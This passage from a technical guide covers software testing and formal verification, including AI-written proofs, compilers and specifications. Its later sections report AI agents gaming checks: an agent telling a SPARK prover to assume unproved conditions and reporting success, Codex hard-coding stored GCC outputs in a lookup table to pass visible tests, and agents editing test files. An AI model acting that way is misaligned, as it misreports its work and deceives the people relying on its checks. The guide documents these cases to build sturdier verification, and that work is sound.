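The change may also make no difference. Görz and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for a stored answer and computes one only if there is none. Without the lookup, the program is slower but returns the same result. Studies they cite suggest that 10% to 23% of mutants may be of this kind, so catching every mutant is not a realistic goal. Somebody has to look at the survivors, or at least a sample of them.

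Planted faults resemble many real ones. Görz and colleagues examined the repairs of 100 recent security vulnerabilities and found that, in 71 cases, one of the small changes they use to plant faults would bring the vulnerability back. But the share of planted faults caught is not the probability that the program is correct. Small changes to existing code are a poor substitute for the faults that arise when a programmer misunderstands or leaves out a requirement.

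### What to report

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any claim that a treatment caused no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied and for how long. "We ran 200,000 tests and found no differences" covers only the second. A reader also needs to know what the tests did not exercise. CompCert4Lean lists these gaps, including features of C that its test programs rarely use, such as function pointers.

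For the hotel program, a useful report might contain the following:

- **Inputs:** The generator drew each booking independently, with 1 to 30 nights, 1 to 6 guests and extra weight on the first and last days of each season. Coverage guidance was off.
- **Count:** The harness ran 200,000 bookings and discarded 1,900 that timed out. The other 198,100 showed no disagreement, so the disagreement rate for completed bookings drawn in this way is probably below 1.6 in 100,000.
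- **Coverage:** The tests ran 94% of the lines in the code and every line of the model.
- **Planted faults:** The harness caught 82 of 100. It missed 13 of the 15 in cancellations because it does not compare refunds. The other five survivors make no difference to any permitted booking.
- **Never exercised:** Group bookings, payments in foreign currencies, and two guests trying to book the last room at the same moment.

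A reader of this report could reasonably rely on the program's prices for ordinary stays, but should ask for a comparison of refunds before the hotel uses the program for cancellations.

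## Proving equivalence, and what remains to be tested after a proof

A proof that the code matches its model covers every permitted input, including the rare ones that random tests miss. In the past, such proofs took too much work for most software. The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026).

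AI systems have made proofs much cheaper. ImperialViolet had language models prove four properties of a function that builds decoding tables for the Zstandard compression format, which took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20-a-month subscription. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. Despite that fuzzing, the work found bugs that nobody had noticed for years.

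A proof is most worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences, attackers can choose the inputs, and someone can state the right answer precisely. A rule about who may open a file is a good candidate, but the look of a hotel's booking page is not, because nobody can define exactly what makes a page look good.

### Checking one optimisation at a time

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking a compiler's output after every run instead of proving the compiler correct once. Developers can then change the compiler without redoing a proof. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied this method to GCC by comparing a program's intermediate code before and after each optimisation. Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues presented in 2021, applies it to LLVM automatically and without changes to the compiler.

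Alive2 relies on a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Let S be a function before optimisation and T the same function afterwards. In the simplest case, the solver looks for an input x such that

S(x) is defined, and T(x) is undefined or T(x) ≠ S(x)

Any such x is a counterexample, which shows that the optimisation is wrong. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the optimisation is correct for this function.

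Suppose a compiler replaces `x * 2 / 2` with `x`, where x is a signed 8-bit number (−128 to 127) and overflow is undefined. For every x from −64 to 63, the multiplication is defined and both versions return x. For any other x, the multiplication overflows (64 * 2 would be 128, for example), so the original is undefined and the new version may return anything. The solver finds no counterexample, so the change is correct.

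The reverse change, from `x` to `x * 2 / 2`, is wrong because `x` is defined for every number, but `x * 2 / 2` is undefined for 64. The solver would report such an input. Because a change can be correct in one direction and wrong in the other, Alive2 checks Leroy's looser requirement, that the new program does only what the old one was allowed to do, instead of strict equivalence. Even the first change is wrong in a language where overflow wraps around, as it does for Java's integers, because 64 × 2 becomes −128 and half of that is −64.

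A tester could try all 256 inputs here, but the same query for 64-bit numbers covers 2⁶⁴ inputs. Solvers are often slow, however, when a program multiplies or divides two unknown numbers. They also have more work if the original program permits several results, because they must then show that none of the permitted choices could produce the new program's result.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs. The tests had been passing because they compare the optimised code with what the developers expected, which was sometimes wrong. The work also led to eight corrections to LLVM's reference manual. Alive2's verdicts depend on its description of LLVM's intermediate language, so an unclear manual can make them wrong.

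**Loops** are the main gap. Alive2 unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and ignores longer runs. If a loop adds up nightly hotel rates and Alive2 unrolls it eight times, the result covers stays of up to eight nights and would miss a faulty discount that starts on the fourteenth. If the program accepts at most 30 nights, 30 repetitions are enough to cover every stay, but the formula grows with each one, and the solver may run out of time.

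A time-out is not evidence for or against equivalence. A tester who counts time-outs as passes may overlook the most complicated functions, which are the most likely to contain mistakes. It is better to report separately how many functions the solver proved, refuted and could not decide.

Checking a test program this way covers all of its inputs, but a different program may still expose a compiler bug. Testers therefore combine Alive2 with generators such as Optimuzz.

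### An untrusted producer and a trusted checker

CompCert uses the same idea inside a verified compiler. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage its instructions work on, while a program may have hundreds of variables. The register allocator decides where each variable goes. Finding a good allocation is hard, but checking one is fairly easy. CompCert therefore leaves the allocator unproved and checks each allocation with a validator that is proved correct in Coq. If the validator rejects an allocation, the compiler stops with an error. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) describes this validator.

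Suppose a function receives `a`, `b` and `c` in registers 1, 2 and 3:

`t = a + b; u = t * c; return u;`

The allocator produces this:

`r1 = r1 + r2; r1 = r1 * r3; return r1;`

The validator works backwards:

1. The program returns register 1, so `u` must be there at the end.
2. Before the multiplication, `t` must therefore be in register 1 and `c` in register 3.
3. Before the addition, `a` must be in register 1, `b` in register 2 and `c` in register 3. The function receives them there, so the validator accepts.

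A faulty allocator might produce `r3 = r1 + r2; r1 = r3 * r3; return r1;`. Before the multiplication, register 3 would have to hold both `t` and `c`. But the addition has just overwritten `c` there with `t`, so the validator rejects the code.

The proof covers only the validator, so CompCert's developers can replace the allocator with a better one. A validator may reject a correct allocation, in which case the user gets an error message instead of a wrong program.

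This arrangement suits AI-written code because the check doesn't depend on how the code was written. A language model may give a different answer each time, and nobody can prove that it is always right, but a checker can examine each answer. In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2025), Taneja, Laird and colleagues had a language model rewrite loops to process several array elements at once, then used Alive2 to compare the old and new versions. They verified 38.2% of the results on a standard benchmark. Some of the others may also be correct, because such a check can end without a verdict.

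ImperialViolet tried something similar in Lean in July 2026, aiming to let language models optimise assembly code freely. A solver could prove that tiny assembly functions matched their Lean counterparts. But even the proof for an example that counts the 1s in a number needed more memory than the computer had, and neither ImperialViolet nor the models could get the method to scale.

By late November, Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, had done this for every algorithm that a widely used Python library needs. Language models wrote assembly code for six types of processor, along with Lean proofs that the code matches the specifications and that its running time does not depend on secret data. Language models also wrote the specifications of the algorithms and processors. People have to review those specifications, but they don't need to review the code or the proofs.

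The part that has to be trusted can be small compared with the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind agents that proved security properties of the reference code for the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. The proofs are about the machine code, so no compiler has to be trusted.

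But the producer must not be able to weaken the check. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a language designed for proofs. When one agent could not prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed this during a review and forbade it, but the agent later marked pieces of code as exempt from proof instead. Philipp couldn't forbid that altogether, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, needs the exemption.

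### From Rust to Lean

Solvers work best on short pieces of code. For a whole library, a team can translate the code into a proof assistant and prove that it matches a separate specification. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft does this for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure.

The translator is Aeneas. In Rust, a function can change an array in place. Aeneas turns it into a Lean function that takes the old array and returns a new one. This works because Rust strictly limits when two parts of a program can refer to the same data, so nothing else can change the array in the meantime. The Lean function also shows how the Rust code might fail. Take a simple hotel price:

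`fn price(nights: u32, rate: u32) -> u32 { nights * rate }`

In Lean, the function's result is either a number or a failure, because the product may not fit into 32 bits. A theorem that the function returns the right price therefore needs a condition on its inputs, and a reviewer can check whether real bookings meet that condition.

The specification comes from the published standard, not from the code. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, and it should resist quantum computers. One part of it transforms an array of 256 numbers in three nested loops. Microsoft's Lean specification has the same three loops, so a reviewer can compare it with the standard line by line. The team also runs the specification on official test vectors, which are inputs with known results. The theorem states that, for any valid array, the translated Rust function gives the same result as the specification.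 This avoids the main weakness of an extracted model, because a mistake in the code now makes it disagree with a specification that is independent of it.

SymCrypt also contains versions for particular processors. The team translates the code once for each type of processor and combines the results in one model. Some processor-specific instructions are described in short Lean definitions, which people have to review. AI agents help draft specifications and write proofs, but Lean checks the proofs, and the agents don't have to change the Rust code. The first release includes complete proofs for the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in preview versions of Windows. A dashboard shows programmers what each theorem assumes, so they can object to a condition without reading Lean.

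In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) found that AI provers in early 2026 handled routine steps well, such as working through each branch of an `if`. The team still had to find the facts that stay true on every pass through a loop and decide which assumptions to make about outside code. These observations come from two finished theorems and some informal experiments, and AlphaProof Code has since gone much further.

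The translator remains a risk. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines how hax translates Rust into F*, another proof language, and presents five examples of insecure code that exploit differences between the two. All five compile, pass functional tests and translate without a warning. Kobeissi designed them to exploit these differences, so they don't show how often the problem affects code written in good faith. But they matter for AI-written code, since an agent that tries many variants may accidentally produce one that the proof tool accepts for the wrong reason. Klaus and colleagues kept to simple functions without unbounded loops, for which they consider hax reliable.

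### A correct model and a crashed node

Computers in the Monad blockchain's network agree on the order of transactions before running them, so they have to be sure that each sender will still be able to pay the fee later. A rule reserves part of every account for this purpose. In July 2025, a team at Category Labs, which develops Monad, spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that every accepted transaction in a formal model can pay its fee.

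The proof attempt exposed a mistake before anyone had written the code. The draft rule checked only the sender's balance at the end of a transaction, although a transaction can also empty somebody else's account. The team corrected the rule and finished the proof. After programmers implemented the rule in C++, a computer on the test network crashed because a transaction's fee could not be paid.

The cause was parallel execution. To save time, Monad runs transactions simultaneously on provisional balances and reruns a transaction if a value it relied on has changed. Category Labs had just relaxed this in a separate change, to let a transaction record that it needed, say, at least 1 coin in an account instead of an exact balance. The new fee check read balances without recording what it relied on. The fault showed only when certain transactions overlapped, and other computers on the network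 kept running. The model did not cover parallel execution, so the proof could not reveal the problem. Ordinary differential testing might well have missed it too, since the same input usually gives the right answer.

Category Labs later proved that the C++ function matches the model, and says such a proof would have caught the fault. Its C++ tool copies the structure of the program into Rocq almost unchanged, and separate rules define what each kind of statement does. This makes proofs longer than with Aeneas, but the translation is simpler and so easier to trust.

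A similar proof found a fault that tests can easily miss. A Category Labs function had to read 64 bytes stored as two neighbouring arrays of 32, and it did so by reading past the end of the first array into the second. This normally works because the bytes are next to each other in memory, but it is undefined behaviour in C++, so the function could pass every test today and fail after a compiler update. Category Labs wrote a small program with the same flaw and compiled it with GCC. The program overwrote the value 123 with 0 and then returned 123.

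Claude Opus 4.8 found neither fault when the team asked it to review the code. When the team gave it the formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus one. It found the parallel-execution bug when the team gave it the same specification and asked for a counterexample. Category Labs now asks agents for counterexamples before proofs, because an agent may spend days trying to prove something false. The sample is small, but the advice is easy to follow.

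The proof about fees still rests on seven assumptions about how transactions run, and the team has not verified the part of the check written in Rust. Each assumption is stated precisely, so a tester could check it on random transactions.

### Fuzzing a program that has a proof

The clearest test of such a boundary so far is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original.

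kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in April 2026. A Claude agent received the code without the theorems and documentation, so that it would not give up on a program it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105 million executions, with tools that detect memory errors. It found none in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other bugs.

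The first was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A ZIP file includes a record of how large its contents are. The agent made a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes, and lean-zip crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The standard `unzip` program first checks the recorded size against the size of the file.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far past the end of them. This is a classic security hole, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Proofs about lean-zip could not exclude it, because they assume that the runtime works.

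The clean result for lean-zip itself is impressive, but the fuzzers tested only for crashes and memory errors, not for wrong output. The evidence for correct decompression is therefore the proof, not the 105 million runs. The archive code also had no memory errors of its own, although nobody had proved anything about it. Lean's built-in protections are probably a large part of the reason.

### Faults in the proof checker

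Reid Barton's remark that a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code cannot lead to a false theorem does not hold when a proof runs compiled code and accepts the answer. Lean allows this, and it is much faster than working out the answer in the logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses such a mismatch to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. If a program requested one byte at a very large position in a text, Lean's logic gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. It was therefore possible to prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

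Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Even without the fix, a reader could have spotted the trick, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the compiler's correctness. Anyone who receives proofs from an AI agent should check that list, since an agent pushed to finish a proof may find such a shortcut without meaning to deceive.

The kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check of a proof, could also contain a mistake. A June 2026 talk on Lean describes a public website where people submit their own kernels. Besides the official kernel, which is written in C++, there are versions in Rust and in Lean itself. Differential testing works here too, because if one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

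### The dispute over libcrux

Disagreement about what a proof covers became public in February 2026, over Cryspen's cryptographic library libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs. One caused decryption failures in Signal. Another was a 32-bit counter that returned to zero after reaching its maximum, so the program would reuse a number meant to be used only once. With a common encryption method, this lets an attacker forge messages.

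The other four were inside the verified part, in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company, explains three of them:

- ML-KEM compresses numbers and later decompresses them, rounding each time. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor first. The specification of decompression used the constant that belongs to compression, where the divisor is different. It therefore turned a 1-bit 0 into 832 instead of 0.
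- The specification of encryption left out a step that converts numbers back from one representation to another before adding them.
- A supporting theorem stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit.

The fourth concerned another algorithm, ML-DSA. According to Symbolic Software (2026), an incorrect specification of multiplication made some of the proofs' assumptions false.

None of the four made the library return a wrong answer. In the first two cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. A completed proof would have exposed both errors, because nobody can prove that correct code matches an incorrect specification. But the build settings made the proof tool accept some modules without checking them, including the relevant ones. Symbolic Software found no script in the project that turned on the full check, while a status page listed some of these modules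 as fully verified.

Cryspen, a company that sells verification, published an unusually frank account of the method's limits just before Kobeissi published these four faults. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) stressed that libcrux was an early version and only partly verified, and wrote that manual review and testing are "as essential for verified libraries" as for others. The post also describes nine years of experience with HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified code. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the platform-specific code among 1,800 unverified lines of C. This experience supports testing both the specifications and the unverified code around a proof.

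Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. If "bug" means code that gives wrong results, the four faults don't contradict him. But according to the post, every change must pass verification of all the code, which is hard to reconcile with the build settings Symbolic Software describes. Symbolic Software sells security services and wrote in a hostile tone, but it quotes the files and line numbers, so others can check its findings. Cryspen repaired two faults in the ML-DSA code in March and credited the finder. In its advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26*, it credits Kobeissi with finding two more.

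Running the decompression specification on a single 1-bit value would have revealed the wrong constant. Microsoft tests its specifications on official examples to catch mistakes of this kind.

Comparing libraries provides evidence about their code that does not depend on anyone's proofs. *Roughly one in twelve* (2026) describes a harness that ran five implementations of ML-KEM against each other, including libcrux and a second library with formal proofs. In about 181 million calls, libcrux never disagreed with the others on the functions they share. The harness ran libcrux as C code that a chain of tools had generated from the Rust, so it also tested that translation, which the proofs do not cover.

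The harness found one defect, in a library from the internet company Cloudflare. ML-KEM stores numbers below 3,329 in 12 bits, which can hold values up to 4,095. The standard requires programs to reject a key containing a number of 3,329 or more, but Cloudflare's library silently corrected such numbers when it loaded a private key. All five libraries might still share a misreading of the standard. Each part of the harness also ran for only three minutes, on random changes to valid data, so the 181 million calls are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

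### Which check caught what

Philipp's project gives a more orderly picture because the same person recorded what each check found. AI agents wrote about 78,000 lines of cryptography and network software, apart from one small module that a person wrote. The prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. Besides the proofs, Philipp used official test vectors and connected the programs to independent ones such as OpenSSH. Three faults illustrate the division of labour:

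| Fault | Why the prover accepted it | What caught it |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption method, FrodoKEM, packed two bits into each number, which is right only for its smallest variant | No condition described the correct packing | Test vectors for the larger variants |
| The SSH program combined the ingredients of its keys in the wrong order | No condition described the order | The first encrypted message to OpenSSH |
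| An agent told the prover to assume conditions it could not prove | The prover takes assumptions as true | Human review |

Some tests also failed to detect the first two faults. The FrodoKEM code gave the right results on the test vectors for the smallest variant, and the SSH program completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH because that exchange does not use the faulty keys. A tester who stopped there would have missed both faults, despite a complete proof and passing tests.

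For FrodoKEM and SSH, the agents proved only that the programs never fail with errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. Philipp presents the FrodoKEM fault as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the agents had proved nothing about whether the results were right. The large number of proved conditions is therefore easy to misread. For methods with simpler mathematics, such as AES encryption, the agents did prove that the results match a model, and Philipp reports no such fault there.

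A proof about a program's results cannot show whether its running time reveals a secret key. Philipp checked for this with two measuring tools and made the agents repeat their work until the tools reported no problem. Agents also wrote some of the tests, and an agent that misreads a standard may make the same mistake in the code and in the tests. OpenSSH was a better check because other people had written it.

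### Testing across the boundary

In nearly all of these cases, the fault was in something the proof took for granted. Before testing a program that has a proof, it therefore makes sense to write down what the proof covers and what it assumes. Each assumption then suggests a test:

| What the proof takes for granted | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The specification describes what people want | Run it on official examples and compare it with independent implementations |
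| Models of library functions and processor instructions match the real ones | Run both on the same inputs, as Cryspen does for its library models |
| The translator, compiler and runtime work | Compare the compiled program with the model, including at extreme sizes and values |
| Code without proofs passes on correct data | Send malformed input through the finished program's public interface |
| The proof tool checked everything | Rerun all proofs with no modules skipped, list the assumptions and use a second kernel |
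| Properties outside the theorem don't matter | Measure running time and memory use |

These tests should start and end outside the proved part. Suppose a team has proved that the hotel program's price function matches its model. Another million random calls to that function would mostly test the compiler. A better test submits a booking through the website and compares the amount on the bill with the model's price. This also tests the code that reads the dates, finds the right season and rounds the total, none of which has a proof. The tests should also include bookings the website ought to refuse, such as a stay of four billion nights. The theorem about the price excludes that booking by assumption, so the unproved code has to reject it.

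## Checking an implementation that an AI wrote or changed

Most AI-written programs have not been proved correct, so their users depend on tests. An experiment with a C compiler illustrates what tests can reveal about such a program and what they can miss. In early 2026, a team of 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in Rust in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the compiler has about 100,000 lines of code, can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access, and Carlini mostly let them choose their own tasks.

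### GCC as the reference

Each agent could work on a different failure in a test suite, because a suite contains hundreds of separate programs. The Linux kernel is a single very large program, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, repaired it separately and overwrote each other's work.

Carlini solved this with GCC, which served as a compiler known to be good. A new harness compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, then checked the combined kernel:

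1. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
2. If it failed, the harness moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the location of the fault.

Agents with different selections could find and fix different faults at the same time. Delta debugging helped to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

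This method needs a trusted program with the same parts as the new one. For example, if the old hotel program has separate functions for nightly rates, discounts and taxes, a tester can replace one function at a time with its new version and see which replacement changes the bill. But the method is a coarse check for a kernel, because a kernel may keep working despite a wrong calculation in a rarely used part.

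### What random programs found

Regehr (2026) cites a GitHub report that the new compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Both rates are very high for a compiler that passes 99% of most test suites.

Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop, shortened each program that the compiler got wrong, and asked OpenAI's Codex to repair the compiler and add a regression test. Codex got only the shortened programs and two reference compilers, GCC and LLVM. One of the shortened programs contains, in essence, these lines:

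`unsigned a = 3357492005; int b; b = a / (long)3;`

The correct value of `b` is 1,119,164,001. Regehr does not say which repair fixed this program, but Codex's summary of one of them fits it well. Division is slow, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. To divide x by 3, a compiler can calculate

x × 1,431,655,766 / 2³², rounded down

Dividing by 2³² is fast because the processor only has to drop the last 32 bits. The multiplier is slightly more than a third of 2³², so the result before rounding is too large by ⅔ × x/2³². Rounding down still gives the right answer if this excess is less than ⅓, because x/3 is at least ⅓ below the next whole number. The shortcut therefore works for every x from 0 to 2³¹ − 1, the largest signed 32-bit integer.

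But `a` is unsigned and larger than that. Its excess is about 0.52, which raises 1,119,164,001.67 to 1,119,164,002.19, so rounding down gives 1,119,164,002 instead of 1,119,164,001. According to Codex's summary, the compiler had wrongly marked many unsigned numbers as fitting into the signed range, and so used a shortcut meant for signed ones. With this multiplier, about one in six unsigned 32-bit numbers gives a wrong quotient, but a test that divides only small numbers always passes.

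After 11 repairs, YARPGen ran about 200,000 tests overnight without finding another miscompilation. Regehr then switched to Csmith, which also found none in about 200,000 tests.

The Csmith result is the more informative of the two because Csmith was a held-out test, which played no part in writing or repairing the compiler. Codex had made all its repairs in response to YARPGen programs. If it had merely added special cases for those programs, about one Csmith program in seven would presumably still have exposed a fault. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised to its original tests that it could not be repaired at all.

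### What the clean runs left open

The rule-of-three limit for these runs applies only to programs like those the generators produce. Both generators, which Regehr's research group developed, cover only part of C, and Regehr expects more bugs outside that part. The 11 bugs were also basic, the kind a programmer might introduce without having read the C standard carefully. Random testing of established compilers mostly finds bugs in their optimisers, and Claude's compiler hardly optimises.

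Regehr checked only whether the repairs passed the tests. One attempted repair went badly wrong because the shortened program contained undefined behaviour, but Regehr noticed and discarded it. Claude and Codex were trained on many C compilers, so they might do worse on less familiar kinds of program.

One large gap concerns programs that are not valid C. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave Claude's compiler 299 further tests, of which it passed 83.3%. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as this one, which tries to leave a loop although there is none:

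`int main() { break; return 0; }`

The compiler accepts the invalid code without reporting a problem. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* found the same weakness and suggests that it arises because language models learn mainly from code that compiles. Csmith and YARPGen generate only valid programs, so even a billion passing tests from them would not have revealed it.

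The Shape of Code also found code for an optimisation that the compiler apparently never performs. As with GraalVM's optimisations, comparing outputs can't expose this, so a reviewer would have to inspect the machine code.

### Keeping one generator from the agent

An agent that sees test results can change its program until the tests pass. Passing those tests is then much weaker evidence that the program is correct. The rule of three assumes that nobody has used the test inputs to choose the program.

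Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents received a written specification and visible tests that each covered a single feature. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining, grouping and filtering tables, and the pieces could not work together.

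The worst case was another C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run kept the table version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

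Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the programs were unfinished in ways that the visible tests didn't detect. Combining features is also harder than handling them one at a time, so the difference between the two scores reflects more than cheating. Adding visible tests that combined features did not reliably narrow the gap, which fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

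A random generator is a better defence than a fixed set of tests, because an agent cannot store answers in a table for inputs that do not exist yet. But the agent can still adapt its program to the kinds of input the generator tends to produce. If the hotel generator never produces a cancellation, the tests won't reveal to the agent that refunds are wrong. A tester should therefore keep a second generator that the agent never sees and that tends to produce different inputs. Writing one now takes little work, as Vikram's experiment with AI-written generators showed.

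The second generator remains a held-out test only while the agent learns nothing from it. If the generator finds a fault, the agent will usually need the failing input to repair the program. The tester can pass that input on, but will then need a new generator, or at least a substantially changed one, for the next independent check. Regehr didn't need another generator because Csmith found nothing after the repairs.

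The agent should also have no way to change the check. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store expected answers or edit the test files, and saw both Codex and Claude Code cheat openly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other methods, including changing expected outputs and skipping tests. When the check compares a model with code, an agent could cheat by editing the model, widening the tolerance for prices or adding a failing input to the list of exclusions. The model, the tolerance and the list should therefore be stored where the agent can't write to them.

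The finished program should also run without access to the reference. Claude's C compiler calls GCC to generate the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was too large. Carlini discloses this, but a tester who did not know it would be comparing GCC with itself for that code.

Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the agents' code was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests added little. Hidden tests are still needed, because a reader looking for tricks may well approve the database program, whose pieces all look reasonable, even though a query that combines them fails at once.

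### When the model and the code share a mistake

Suppose a hotel offers "10% off from the seventh night", which could mean 10% off the whole stay or only off the seventh and later nights. If one AI system writes both the formal model and the code, it may choose the same reading for both. The model and the code will then agree on every booking, even if a hidden generator produces the bookings, because the expected prices still come from the model.

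Researchers have studied shared mistakes since the 1980s because of N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and a majority vote decides the output. This works best if the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both would fail on only one input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote programs from the same specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually. But according to The Shape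 of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used the original specification, 23 language models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if the versions failed independently.

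Most of the faulty versions contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), which lie almost on a line, the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05, but a circle of radius 1 around (1, 0) contains them all. A program with this mistake would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

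Versions often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different programming languages or by different agent systems. In 121 of the 210 pairs of faulty versions, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing the programs in such a pair would probably have revealed nothing, even on all million inputs. If a tester had picked one of the 21 faulty versions and compared it with another of the 48 at random, the chance of getting such a pair would have been about one in four. A second AI-written version would therefore have exposed most of the faulty programs, so it is a useful check but not a sufficient one on its own.

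*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems, 12 language models and five programming languages. Having five programs vote on each answer achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution had almost no effect. Failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs, though part of that increase may only reflect the larger number of edge-case tests.

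It is unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the opposite for multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed among the three wrong answers, and more accurate models agreed more often. A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so Nogueira and colleagues' result is probably the better guide here, but the models they tested are no longer recent.

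### Five versions of a drawing program

Comparing versions of a program can expose unstated choices even when the versions have a common origin. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes five versions of a drawing program that Hickey built with Claude in about 120 hours of evening work, using Rust, Swift, OCaml, Python and a web browser. All five read the same 23,000-line specification of the program's panels, tools and menus. Hickey compared them largely by hand, working through numbered scenarios in each version.

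One scenario concerns colours, which the program can describe by hue, saturation and brightness. If a user reduces the saturation to zero, the colour turns grey and its hue no longer matters. The Python and Rust versions then set the hue to zero, so a green turned red when the user increased the saturation again. The OCaml and Swift versions kept the hue, so the green came back. The specification had not covered this case, and Hickey added a rule that the program must keep the hue.

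A similar difference arose with printing inks. When black reached 100%, three of the four main versions set the other inks to zero and one kept their values. Hickey decided that keeping them was right, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong behaviour. Majorities were reliable in the study of JavaScript engines, but separate teams had written those engines.

Hickey's impression is that the second version reveals most of the gaps in a specification, the third reveals a few subtler ones, and later versions mainly confirm that earlier corrections have been made everywhere. If this holds more widely, a formal model and one implementation provide most of the benefit. But this is one developer's impression of one project. Hickey also acknowledges that a shared specification and shared training data make the versions less independent. A mistake shared by all five versions would have gone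 unnoticed.

### Making shared mistakes less likely

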